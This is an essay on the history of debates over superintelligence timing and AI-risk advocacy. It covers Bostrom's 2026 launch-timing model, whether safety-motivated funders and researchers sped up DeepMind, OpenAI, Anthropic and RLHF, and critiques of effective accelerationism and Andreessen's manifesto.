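In 2002, Bostrom had written that many people would like to live to see the posthuman future themselves. If that is part of what makes this future desirable, he wrote, then even a perfectly smooth transition would count as an existential disaster if it came eighty years later. He called this a profound problem about value but did not pursue it there. He returned to it in 2026 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people who already exist.

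Bostrom compares the choice to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether to have risky surgery, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die each day, so doing nothing is not safe. If people now alive have forty years left on average, and superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. A launch with probability $x$ of killing everybody at once would then lengthen the average life when $(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$, which is true for any $x$ below about 97 per cent.

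That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting might make the launch safer, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate $r$ as safety research advances, while people die at a yearly rate $m_0$ before the launch and at a much lower rate $m_1$ after a successful one. The best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

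or at once, if that comes out negative. In other words, people should wait for as long as another year of research saves more lives on average than the year costs. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about nine years if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If research halves the risk every year, four years are enough. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting is pointless and the model recommends launching immediately, at even odds of killing everyone.

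His assumption about $m_0$ somewhat favours haste. If people have forty years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. That is about 200 million deaths a year, roughly three times the present number. Real death rates start low and rise as people age, so fewer people would die in the first few years of waiting than this model implies.

Bostrom adds models that include discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns, and most of these models recommend modest delays. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully, when there is a real system to test. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire and says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. In his preface to the GreaterWrong version, he said he had set aside the view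 that counts future people for later work that "might never get done". In a LessWrong reply that appears to be his, he would not call the view he had adopted correct, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

Readers mostly responded to the conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, though he counts Bostrom among his biggest influences.

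Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper complicates any account in which safety advocates turned from speed to safety once and for all. Bostrom supplied their main argument for patience, and he has now made one of the more careful arguments for hurry. His hopes for the technology stayed the same, but he changed whose interests he counted. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) justifies a year's delay if it reduces risk by one in a billion. His 2026 model requires a reduction of roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points, for starting risks of up to 50%.

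### Those who did not follow

Max More heard the same warnings but still favoured rapid progress. In the mid-2000s he generalised his reply to Joy into the Proactionary Principle, an alternative to the precautionary principle. According to More's principle, the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and decision-makers should count the benefits that a restriction would forgo as well as the harms it would prevent. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict, whereas Yudkowsky's rule of late 2002 places it on the builder.

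*Astronomical Waste* counts forgone benefits more thoroughly than More did and still favors patience, so his demand to count them doesn't settle the matter. The disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. If most mistakes can be corrected, it makes sense to let people try things and restrict the ones that go wrong, and for most technologies More's rule is the better one. It is little help if the first serious mistake kills everybody. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a study of transhumanism, describes More as defending his version of the philosophy in vain, since more influential transhumanists such as Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict its core tenets.

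Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI and had worked with the Singularity Institute, objected to the confidence of the warning. In 2008 he commented under Yudkowsky's post that studying AI's problems before building an AI was theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics already did. In a 2010 essay he gave the name "Scary Idea" to the Institute's claim that an advanced AI built without a special guarantee of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. He agreed that AI could be dangerous but knew of no rigorous argument that disaster was nearly certain. He expected researchers to learn how to make AI safe by building early systems and studying them.

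Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a related objection in the same comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would finish second and its work would probably make no difference. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a module to add to a finished AI, and that researchers should ignore their rivals to see the problem. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that nobody gains by being first with a plan that ends badly. Nesov's point is true but doesn't answer Legg's objection. If a careless group is going to finish first, the careful group's understanding of the problem can prevent harm only if it persuades the others or overtakes them.

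Hanson doubted that any one group would matter so much. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on their blog in late 2008, and with later additions the exchange fills a book of over 700 pages. Yudkowsky expected that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, in which case its goals would decide everything. Hanson argued from economic history that even great leaps in growth had come from many innovations that spread between competitors. If AI arrives like that, with many systems trading and competing under some sort of law, the exact goals of the first one matter much less, and so does the case for stopping until they are perfect. (How that debate looks now is a matter for the record of forecasts.)

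Hanson's disagreement did not come from rejecting transhumanism. The book's postscript opens with his essay "We Agree: Get Froze", in favour of cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. People who shared this extropian hope could still disagree about whether AI was likely to kill everyone.

### Conversion or continuation

Yudkowsky says that argument changed his mind, and the order of events gives this some support, because his policy changed after his premise did and in the direction the new premise implied. But the argument had been available for years. Bostrom had made it in 1998, and Yudkowsky was on the same mailing list, so hearing a good argument was evidently not enough to persuade him. His own explanation, which is plausible and not very flattering to him, is that he demanded much more of arguments against his position than of arguments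 for it.

Critics see the shift to safety as a more careful pursuit of the same utopia. Gleiberman, writing as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, describes a strategy that inverted transhumanism's techno-optimism into a concern with safety and existential risk, while still advocating the creation of the same technologies. The claim about continued advocacy is accurate for the years up to 2008. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, and Yudkowsky intended to build it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky still imagined a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and finally vanish when people no longer needed it.

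"Strategy" is harder to support, because it suggests that the talk of safety was a means of winning acceptance for something else. The early documents show no sign of concealment. Bostrom stated in print that failing to reach the posthuman future would be a disaster, and Yudkowsky wrote openly that he meant to build a superintelligence. By Yudkowsky's own account, caution lost him standing among the researchers he most wanted to impress, so it would have been a poor way to win people over at the time. Talk of danger may have become useful later, when there were donors and governments to persuade, but that claim would need evidence from those years.

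The political theorist Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of transhumanism, offers a reading that doesn't require choosing between sincerity and strategy. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* compares libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman. In her account, the stories transhumanists tell about the future range from revolutionary change, through gradual improvement by ethical enhancement, to reducing existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation in the long term. In her 2021 article *"Staring into the Singularity" and other Posthuman Tales*, she finds that transhumanist visions of the future appear to share an interest in a "cosmic" human destiny but rest on different ideas of who or what makes history.

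Max More trusted free people and markets to produce a good future if nobody stopped them, while the young Eliezer Yudkowsky trusted superintelligence to do it. By 2008 Yudkowsky trusted neither, and thought the outcome depended on whether a few programmers understood the safety problem before anyone built such a machine. Critics are right that the two men imagined the same utopia, but a laboratory following More's rule would go ahead where one following Yudkowsky's would not.

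## 2006–2022: did people who feared AI speed it up?

Several people who took Yudkowsky's warning seriously did not adopt his rule, and instead started or funded laboratories to build what he feared. Critics have since argued that the warnings sped up the arrival of advanced AI more than enthusiasm did. Whether the critics are right depends on how soon others would have built it anyway.

### From the Summits to DeepMind

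Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit in 2006, and it met every year until 2012. Thiel also donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The two men sat on the same panel at the 2009 Summit. The New Atlantis reported that the moderator asked when each panellist had realised he wanted to change the world. Thiel said that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", and Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him not to.

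People who wanted to build AI came to the Summits too. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the one in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Torres points out that Legg had earlier posted on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001 to discuss, among other things, "strategies to accelerate the Singularity".

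Hassabis needed money, and British investors had shown little interest in his first company. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, described how Hassabis won Thiel's backing at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so when they met at the Summit he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch and invested about $2 million. (Torres gives $1.85 million, and the podcast notes in StationLM's *The Last Invention* give $2.5 million.) Mallaby says there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

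The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder, Peter Thiel. According to Mallaby, Hassabis won Thiel over by himself, but at a conference Yudkowsky had helped create.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind in 2011. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AI could end humanity. By late 2012, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel would put in no more money because the investment had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about £400 million. Facebook had offered more, and Elon Musk had also tried to buy the company.

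### OpenAI and Anthropic

Musk's interest in AI seems to have come from Hassabis. In Mallaby's account, Musk told him that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that if his AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would just build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the case for worrying about AI to a wide audience, came out in the summer of 2014, and Musk recommended it on Twitter. The book may have strengthened his fears, but he was already interested in AI, having tried to buy DeepMind months earlier.

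In 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, a start-up investor, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit rival to Google. Their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, left Google to join them. In his Palladium magazine essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor traces the company to a conference held some months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. Musk and Sutskever both signed an open letter on AI safety there. By Landau-Taylor's account, Open Philanthropy, headed by Holden Karnofsky, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky received a board seat in return.

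Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Torres, Tallinn put in $25 million and led the first funding round, which raised $124 million. Landau-Taylor reports that FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, soon invested another $500 million. Bankman-Fried was the second-largest donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud in 2022.

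### The charge

The critics' favourite testimony is a 2023 Twitter post by Altman, suggesting that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up work on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside mainstream opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Torres quotes the post with approval but concedes that Altman was partly trolling. Altman also had a motive for sharing the credit, because Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

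Torres makes several versions of the charge, some stronger than others. The weakest is that AI doomers have sped up the race more than the accelerationists have. This is probably true, but it doesn't show much, since effective accelerationism began in 2022, when all three laboratories already existed. A stronger version is that "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI". For that to be true, the doomers must have done more than each of the academics who developed deep learning, the companies that make the chips, and Google. The strongest version, which Torres thinks one could plausibly argue, is that without the doomers there would probably be no race.

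Landau-Taylor argues that the advocates' strategy over two decades has caused "exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent", and compares them to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal-burning power plants. In his account, the advocates inspired software entrepreneurs to build superintelligence by telling them it was achievable and supremely powerful, and he expects governments to react to that message in the same way. He also says that from 2015 effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences, and that leading advocates began to criticise those laboratories in public only in 2022. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he accuses the advocates more of failing by their own standards than of endangering anyone.

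He adds that they were warned. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether raising awareness of the danger might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that both called this entirely plausible and that neither gave him an argument that the benefits would be greater. This is a critic's memory of conversations twelve years earlier, and it bears more on whether people who feared AI are to blame for speeding it up than on whether they did speed it up.

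### Whether worry moved the founders

Worry about AI was not the main reason for founding DeepMind. Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, and in McDowell (2026) he recalls the 2010 business plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its belief that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI. Legg was much closer to Yudkowsky's circle. In 2011, a year into building AI at DeepMind, he called it his "number 1 risk for this century".

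Thiel's investment in DeepMind mattered most, but it is better evidence that believers in the singularity sped up AI than that people who feared it did. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Keach Hagey's Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), describes Thiel as a mentor of both Altman and Yudkowsky. But nothing in these accounts suggests that he backed DeepMind out of fear. He liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and dropped it when it no longer was. He has since turned against people who worry about AI. In a 2025 lecture, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

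Fear played a much larger part in OpenAI. In the year he co-founded it, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. There were other motives too. Altman and Musk presented Google as an evil profit-making company that shouldn't control the technology, and Mallaby thinks Musk was also bitter at losing DeepMind. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and Hassabis thought they had used what they heard there to double-cross him. According to the programme notes for an interview with Hagey on Keen On America, those involved had said they wanted to avoid a race.

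Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders said they left OpenAI partly because they were concerned about AI alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), and Dario Amodei had said earlier that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity.

Torres explains the apparent contradiction by saying that many of these people thought somebody would eventually build AGI, so it might as well be them. If the founders were right that others would have built it soon anyway, they sped it up very little, and Torres's charge is weak. If they were wrong, the charge is strong and they lose their main excuse for starting. A founder also can't consistently claim that the company made no difference to the pace and that it has given the world more time.

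### What the money and the ideas did

Thiel's investment mattered because it came early. If Mallaby is right that Hassabis had no other backer, DeepMind could not have started in 2010 without Thiel's $2 million. After 2014, Google was spending nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind's research, and another $2 million would have made little difference.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is weaker evidence than its prominence in the story suggests. The $30 million was about three per cent of the roughly $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI announced in 2015, though it may have been a larger share of the money that arrived, since donors don't always pay what they pledge. Landau-Taylor's own account suggests that the grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI, which may have sped up the company's work, slowed it, or neither. Anthropic depended far more on worried donors. The $124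 million round and FTX's $500 million came when the new laboratory had no product to sell, before Amazon invested $4 billion.

Ideas probably mattered more than money at OpenAI, above all in hiring. Google could pay researchers more and give them more computers. Mallaby describes emails that came out during Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which OpenAI's founders told each other that Sutskever would join them because he agreed Google was not virtuous. DeepMind tried hard to stop him. But OpenAI could offer him a mission that Google couldn't, and a large part of it was the argument that AI was too dangerous to leave to a profit-making company. That argument helped OpenAI recruit, which is better evidence that people who feared AI sped it up than any of the grants.

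Altman's post supports this too, but it doesn't show what he would have done if he had never read Yudkowsky. He was an ambitious investor in a city full of people looking for the next big technology, and he might well have gone into AI by 2017 anyway.

### Whether others would have done the same

The two discoveries that did most to make current AI possible came from people who were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. In 2012 Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. It used a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units. According to the StationLM notes, the laboratory had minimal funding and faced larger institutions. Hinton had worked on such networks for decades while most of the field rejected them. Mallaby recounts that when Bostrom once asked Hinton why he continued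 the research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that handles long text efficiently and that nearly all chatbots now use. They were working on ordinary language problems such as translation.

The DeepMind investment can explain only part of AI's progress, because the 2012 result came from work in Toronto that didn't depend on DeepMind. Nobody but Thiel would pay in 2010, but by late 2012 AI was too fashionable for him, and a year or so later Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the company. If Thiel had refused, Hassabis could probably have found money within two to four years. That would have been a long delay for DeepMind, but it would have delayed AI as a whole much less. DeepMind did draw attention to the field,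 especially in 2016, when its program beat a champion at the board game Go. Some of the money and students that followed would otherwise have come later.

OpenAI's role in speeding up AI is harder to dismiss. Its researcher Alec Radford trained transformers to predict the next word in large amounts of text, the method behind the GPT models. In the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defender of the safety researchers calls this a natural thing to do with a transformer and says it had no relationship to alignment. Both points are fair, but Radford did the work at a company founded by people worried about AI, and richer competitors were slow to follow. Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind disparaged OpenAI's approach as all brute force and no intelligence, according to Mallaby, and around 2019 DeepMind underestimated the gains from making models larger.

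OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Google announced PaLM, a larger model of the same kind, in 2022. That two-year gap is a crude measure of OpenAI's lead. It may understate OpenAI's effect, because GPT-3's success probably gave Google a reason to hurry. It may also overstate the effect, because without OpenAI, Sutskever and Radford would presumably have kept working on neural networks elsewhere.

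Anthropic sped up AI development in a way that nobody intended. By Mallaby's account, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022, when OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot and rushed to release ChatGPT first. In fact, Anthropic had built a similar product but was not about to launch it. Within months Hassabis was telling Mallaby, "This is wartime." A company founded and funded by people worried about AI had helped to start a race partly by existing, even though it was holding back at the time. Anthropic's and Google's caution before ChatGPT's launch also counts, as a delay.

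Mallaby leans towards thinking some race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and points to nuclear treaties as proof that even hostile states can cooperate. The reviewer also notes that Musk and Altman seem to have started the contest with Google for reasons unrelated to China. This is a good objection to the claim that this particular race was bound to happen when it did, but much weaker support for Torres's boldest claim. After 2012, several of the world's richest companies had a technique that kept improving as they spent more on it, and they had little need for Yudkowsky to point out that it might be valuable.

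### Training from human feedback

The most technical version of the charge concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers developed for safety reasons. A language model trained only to predict text continues whatever a user types. It may follow a question with three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF changes this by having people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model, over many rounds, towards answers that the second model scores highly.

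Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, joined OpenAI in 2017. He wanted to solve a basic version of the alignment problem first, so that researchers could move on to cases where people can't easily judge an AI's work. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human judgements from the start. By 2019 an OpenAI team had applied the method to language models, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

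Christiano defended his record in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and a critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been that companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF had largely fixed this. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. The critic also didn't think others were about to build a similar system, because Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built one.

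Christiano thought ChatGPT's main novelty was a free and convenient chat window. He argued that people had not noticed how good language models had become and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought that ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples, would have worked nearly as well.

The commenters looked for evidence in two OpenAI models. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. These support his argument less than they seem to, because text-davinci-002 imitated the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. The comparisons therefore test the last step of the method and provide little evidence of how a chatbot would do without human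 ratings. The two models may also have learned from different data.

The critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a test. Bing became notorious in February 2023 for its hostile replies, and the critic thought, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it by the next best method available. If that guess was right, the next best method produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable.

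The disagreement between Christiano and the critic shrank once they put numbers on it. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023, very broadly defined, at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would increase it by two to five per cent. Christiano was happy to accept that, and thought the money might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. His overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT was one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as the average investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. That would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. The critic also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had changed the race itself, which would matter far more than the money. Mallaby's account of the months after the launch makes that chance look fairly high.

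Christiano's more general defence was that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, so they can't account for much of its progress, though they can account for a large share of progress on safety. He also argued that holding back useful methods would only have delayed progress, which would then have arrived more suddenly. The critic had noticed an inconsistency in what his colleagues said. They argued that RLHF did little harm because others would soon have developed it, but also that it did a lot of good because the work might well not have happened without them. Any discount applied to the harm has to apply to the benefit as well. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most scientific work. This is reasonable, but it means he has to accept responsibility for having sped up the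 harms too.

They also disagreed about who counts as "others". In the Alignment Forum copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and would have found this method or something equally good without him. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have refused the work if someone had convinced him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Schulman would probably have replaced Christiano if Christiano alone had stayed away, but not if everyone with safety motives had done so.

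Torres and Landau-Taylor accuse a movement of speeding up AI, so pointing out that each member was replaceable by another doesn't answer them. Each member of a group can truthfully say that a colleague would have done the same work, even if the group together made a large difference.

Christiano's own figures give a rough idea of the scale. In what he called a wild guess, his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who had sped up AI most, though not the top ten, and he had sped it up by a few tenths of a per cent, or a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). Suppose that thirty of those hundred people had come to AI because they feared it, and that each sped it up as much as he did. Together they would have brought it forward by about four months, or by more if most of them would otherwise have been replaced by others in the group. Adding the founders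 and donors, who may have had more effect than he did, could plausibly raise this to a year or two. It would take much more to show that there would have been no race without them. The best evidence would be Google's internal plans for language models in 2018 and 2019, before GPT-3 gave it a reason to hurry, and neither Torres nor Landau-Taylor cites any.

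## 2022–2023: effective accelerationism and the claim to techno-optimism

Effective accelerationism began as a joke about effective altruism. In a Twitter conversation in early 2023, its founders described how it started, and an unofficial transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). A few people who talked on Twitter at three or four in the morning, mostly under pseudonyms, found that they all enjoyed mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, so they picked a name that would annoy them. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, a user called Swarthy published the first newsletter about it on 31 May 2022, and the users Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published a list of principles on 10 July. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

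Verdon had serious reasons too. He said that talented friends of his had become depressed about the future from reading too much LessWrong, and he wanted a culture that would get such people to build things. He called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". Bayeslord had a political worry, which came from reading Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". In it, Bostrom asks what would happen if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. Bayeslord took the paper as a recommendation for world government and a global panopticon, though Bostrom had said only that surviving such an invention might require them, not that they should be set up now. As Bayeslord saw Sam Bankman-Fried and others gain money and influence, he began to find the panopticon plausible.

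When e/acc began in May 2022, hardly anyone in AI safety was publicly asking governments to slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for six months in March 2023. E/acc therefore started as a reaction against a mood and a few papers, and only later had a policy to oppose. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova suggests that it caught on with technologists outside AI because they had been on the defensive since 2016 about social media and much else. Its early supporters included Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

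The word "accelerationism" was already associated with Nick Land, who treats capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and may well outgrow the human species, and who does not offer this as a reason to restrain it. Tan meant something milder. He told a critic that "Technological optimism is at the core of e/acc" and that he was a moderate Democrat. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, treats those remarks as an admission that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism". The extropians have a better claim than Land to be e/acc's ancestors. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by someone who had been on the extropians' mailing list, argues that e/acc is really about everything the list used to discuss, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and space. Eliezer Yudkowsky came from the same list, so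 e/acc's founders were partly mocking people who shared their intellectual origins.

### An argument from physics and markets

Verdon and Bayeslord set out their theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the July 2022 post. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They read this as a bias in the universe towards futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder. Living things do this, and do more of it as they multiply. Intelligence helps because an organism that recognises patterns can find more resources. In their account, companies and states are organisms made of many people. They argue that capitalism directs resources to the ones most useful to civilisation and is therefore itself a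 form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land. E/acc aims to speed this process up, in line with what they call the "will of the universe".

Their case against regulation relies on a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose that a population contains several types, where type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ and grows at rate $w_i$, and the average growth rate is $\bar w$. Types that grow faster than average gain share, so the average rises:

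$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}=\sum_i p_i\,(w_i-\bar w)\,w_i=\operatorname{Var}(w)$$

The average growth rate therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates among the types. If half of all companies grow by 10 per cent a year and half don't grow, average growth starts at 5 per cent and initially rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year. If every company grows by 5 per cent, selection can't raise the average. A regulator who makes everyone do the same thing removes the variance and, on this view, stops civilisation from adapting.

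The mathematics is fine, but "fitness" in it means growth, whether or not the growth is good for anyone, so a company that sells heroin may be very fit. The theorem also describes a contest in which one competitor's failure doesn't harm the others. Suppose a hundred laboratories each have an independent one per cent chance of a serious accident. If an accident ruins only the laboratory that has it, about one laboratory fails and the other ninety-nine learn something. If any accident kills everyone, the chance that humanity survives is about 37 per cent. Verdon granted in the Twitter conversation that more variance means "more potential for downside", and thought the upside worth it. That is a good bet when an accident ruins only one laboratory, but a terrible one when it could kill everyone.

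The step from physics to ethics is weaker still. A contributor to an effective altruist forum, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, calls it the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. A commenter on the founders' post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. According to the forum contributor, e/acc's defenders respond that people who fight the universe will lose. But nobody needs a movement to bring about a certain outcome, and if people can prevent it, the defenders still have to explain why they shouldn't.

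It is also unclear who is supposed to benefit. Verdon and Bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon expects intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. They argue that nobody should worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences taking over, because conscious ones would outcompete them. But they give no evidence that consciousness would help an AI compete. The young Yudkowsky had gone almost as far, but he trusted a superintelligence to discover the right values, whereas Verdon trusts competition to select them.

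Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles believed none of this. A forum writer in *What is up with e/acc* describes most of them as apolitical people who like new technology, expect it to lengthen and improve lives, and regard those who want to slow AI much as they would regard people who wanted to ban penicillin. Another participant disagreed, pointing out that many e/accs speak openly of AI as humanity's successor. Each description probably fits some of the people who used the label.

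A LessWrong commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought e/acc and its opponents differed mainly over whether markets align AI by themselves. This seems close to right. A company whose chatbot insults customers will lose them, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. But customers can punish only the failures they notice and survive, and market pressure works only while people hold the money and can switch the product off. Bayeslord has insisted that e/acc does not oppose alignment research, which he calls "reliability engineering". Calling it that assumes AI will fail the way bridges and aircraft do, often and mildly enough for engineers to learn from the failures.

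### Andreessen's manifesto

In the same Twitter conversation, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he wasn't sure he was a full e/acc. He said society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little change, because without growth, politics becomes a fight over who gets what. Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023.

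Most of the manifesto is about technology in general. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that the first two are running out, which leaves technology. He wants everyone to have as much energy as people in rich countries, and then a thousand times more, mainly from nuclear fission. He thinks the planet could support 50 billion people. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Verdon had been blunter in a Beff Jezos post quoted by Mother Jones, calling donations to charity a waste compared with investing in start-ups.

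In the short part about AI, Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics, so he regards slowing it down as a form of murder. He offers no argument about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves, only his belief that people have always been, and always will be, the masters of technology. His optimism about AI therefore rests mostly on his optimism about technology in general.

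Some of these general claims may not hold for AI. Andreessen writes that comparative advantage, the principle that even a worse producer gains from trading with a better one, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. But if an AI will translate a contract for a dollar and a human translator needs ten hours to do it, she can compete for that job only at ten cents an hour, and the principle does not guarantee that her next best job will pay enough to live on. For three hundred years machines have needed people to run them, so wages rose with productivity. Whether AI will keep needing people is in dispute, and so is whether people will keep control of it. People never lost control of a country to earlier machines, but those machines could not make plans.

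Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but he says little about the ideas themselves. His list includes existential risk, corporate sustainability goals and de-growth, and he describes the people who hold these ideas as victims of *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment and bitterness that has given them mistaken values. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes an essay from that June in which he had divided those who worry about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". The manifesto offers little answer to people who worry about AI but are neither resentful nor seeking a monopoly.

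Andreessen's list of enemies is often wrong about AI safety advocates. He traces a single campaign back sixty years, but "existential risk" became a common term only after Bostrom's 2002 paper. He accuses his enemies of wanting fewer people, but Bostrom's argument for caution in "Astronomical Waste" depends on wanting far more people than Andreessen's 50 billion. The manifesto's first patron saint is Beff Jezos (Verdon), an odd choice given Andreessen's belief that the "techno-capital machine" may be the most pro-human thing there is. Andreessen seems closer to most safety advocates than to Verdon on whether the future has to contain human beings.

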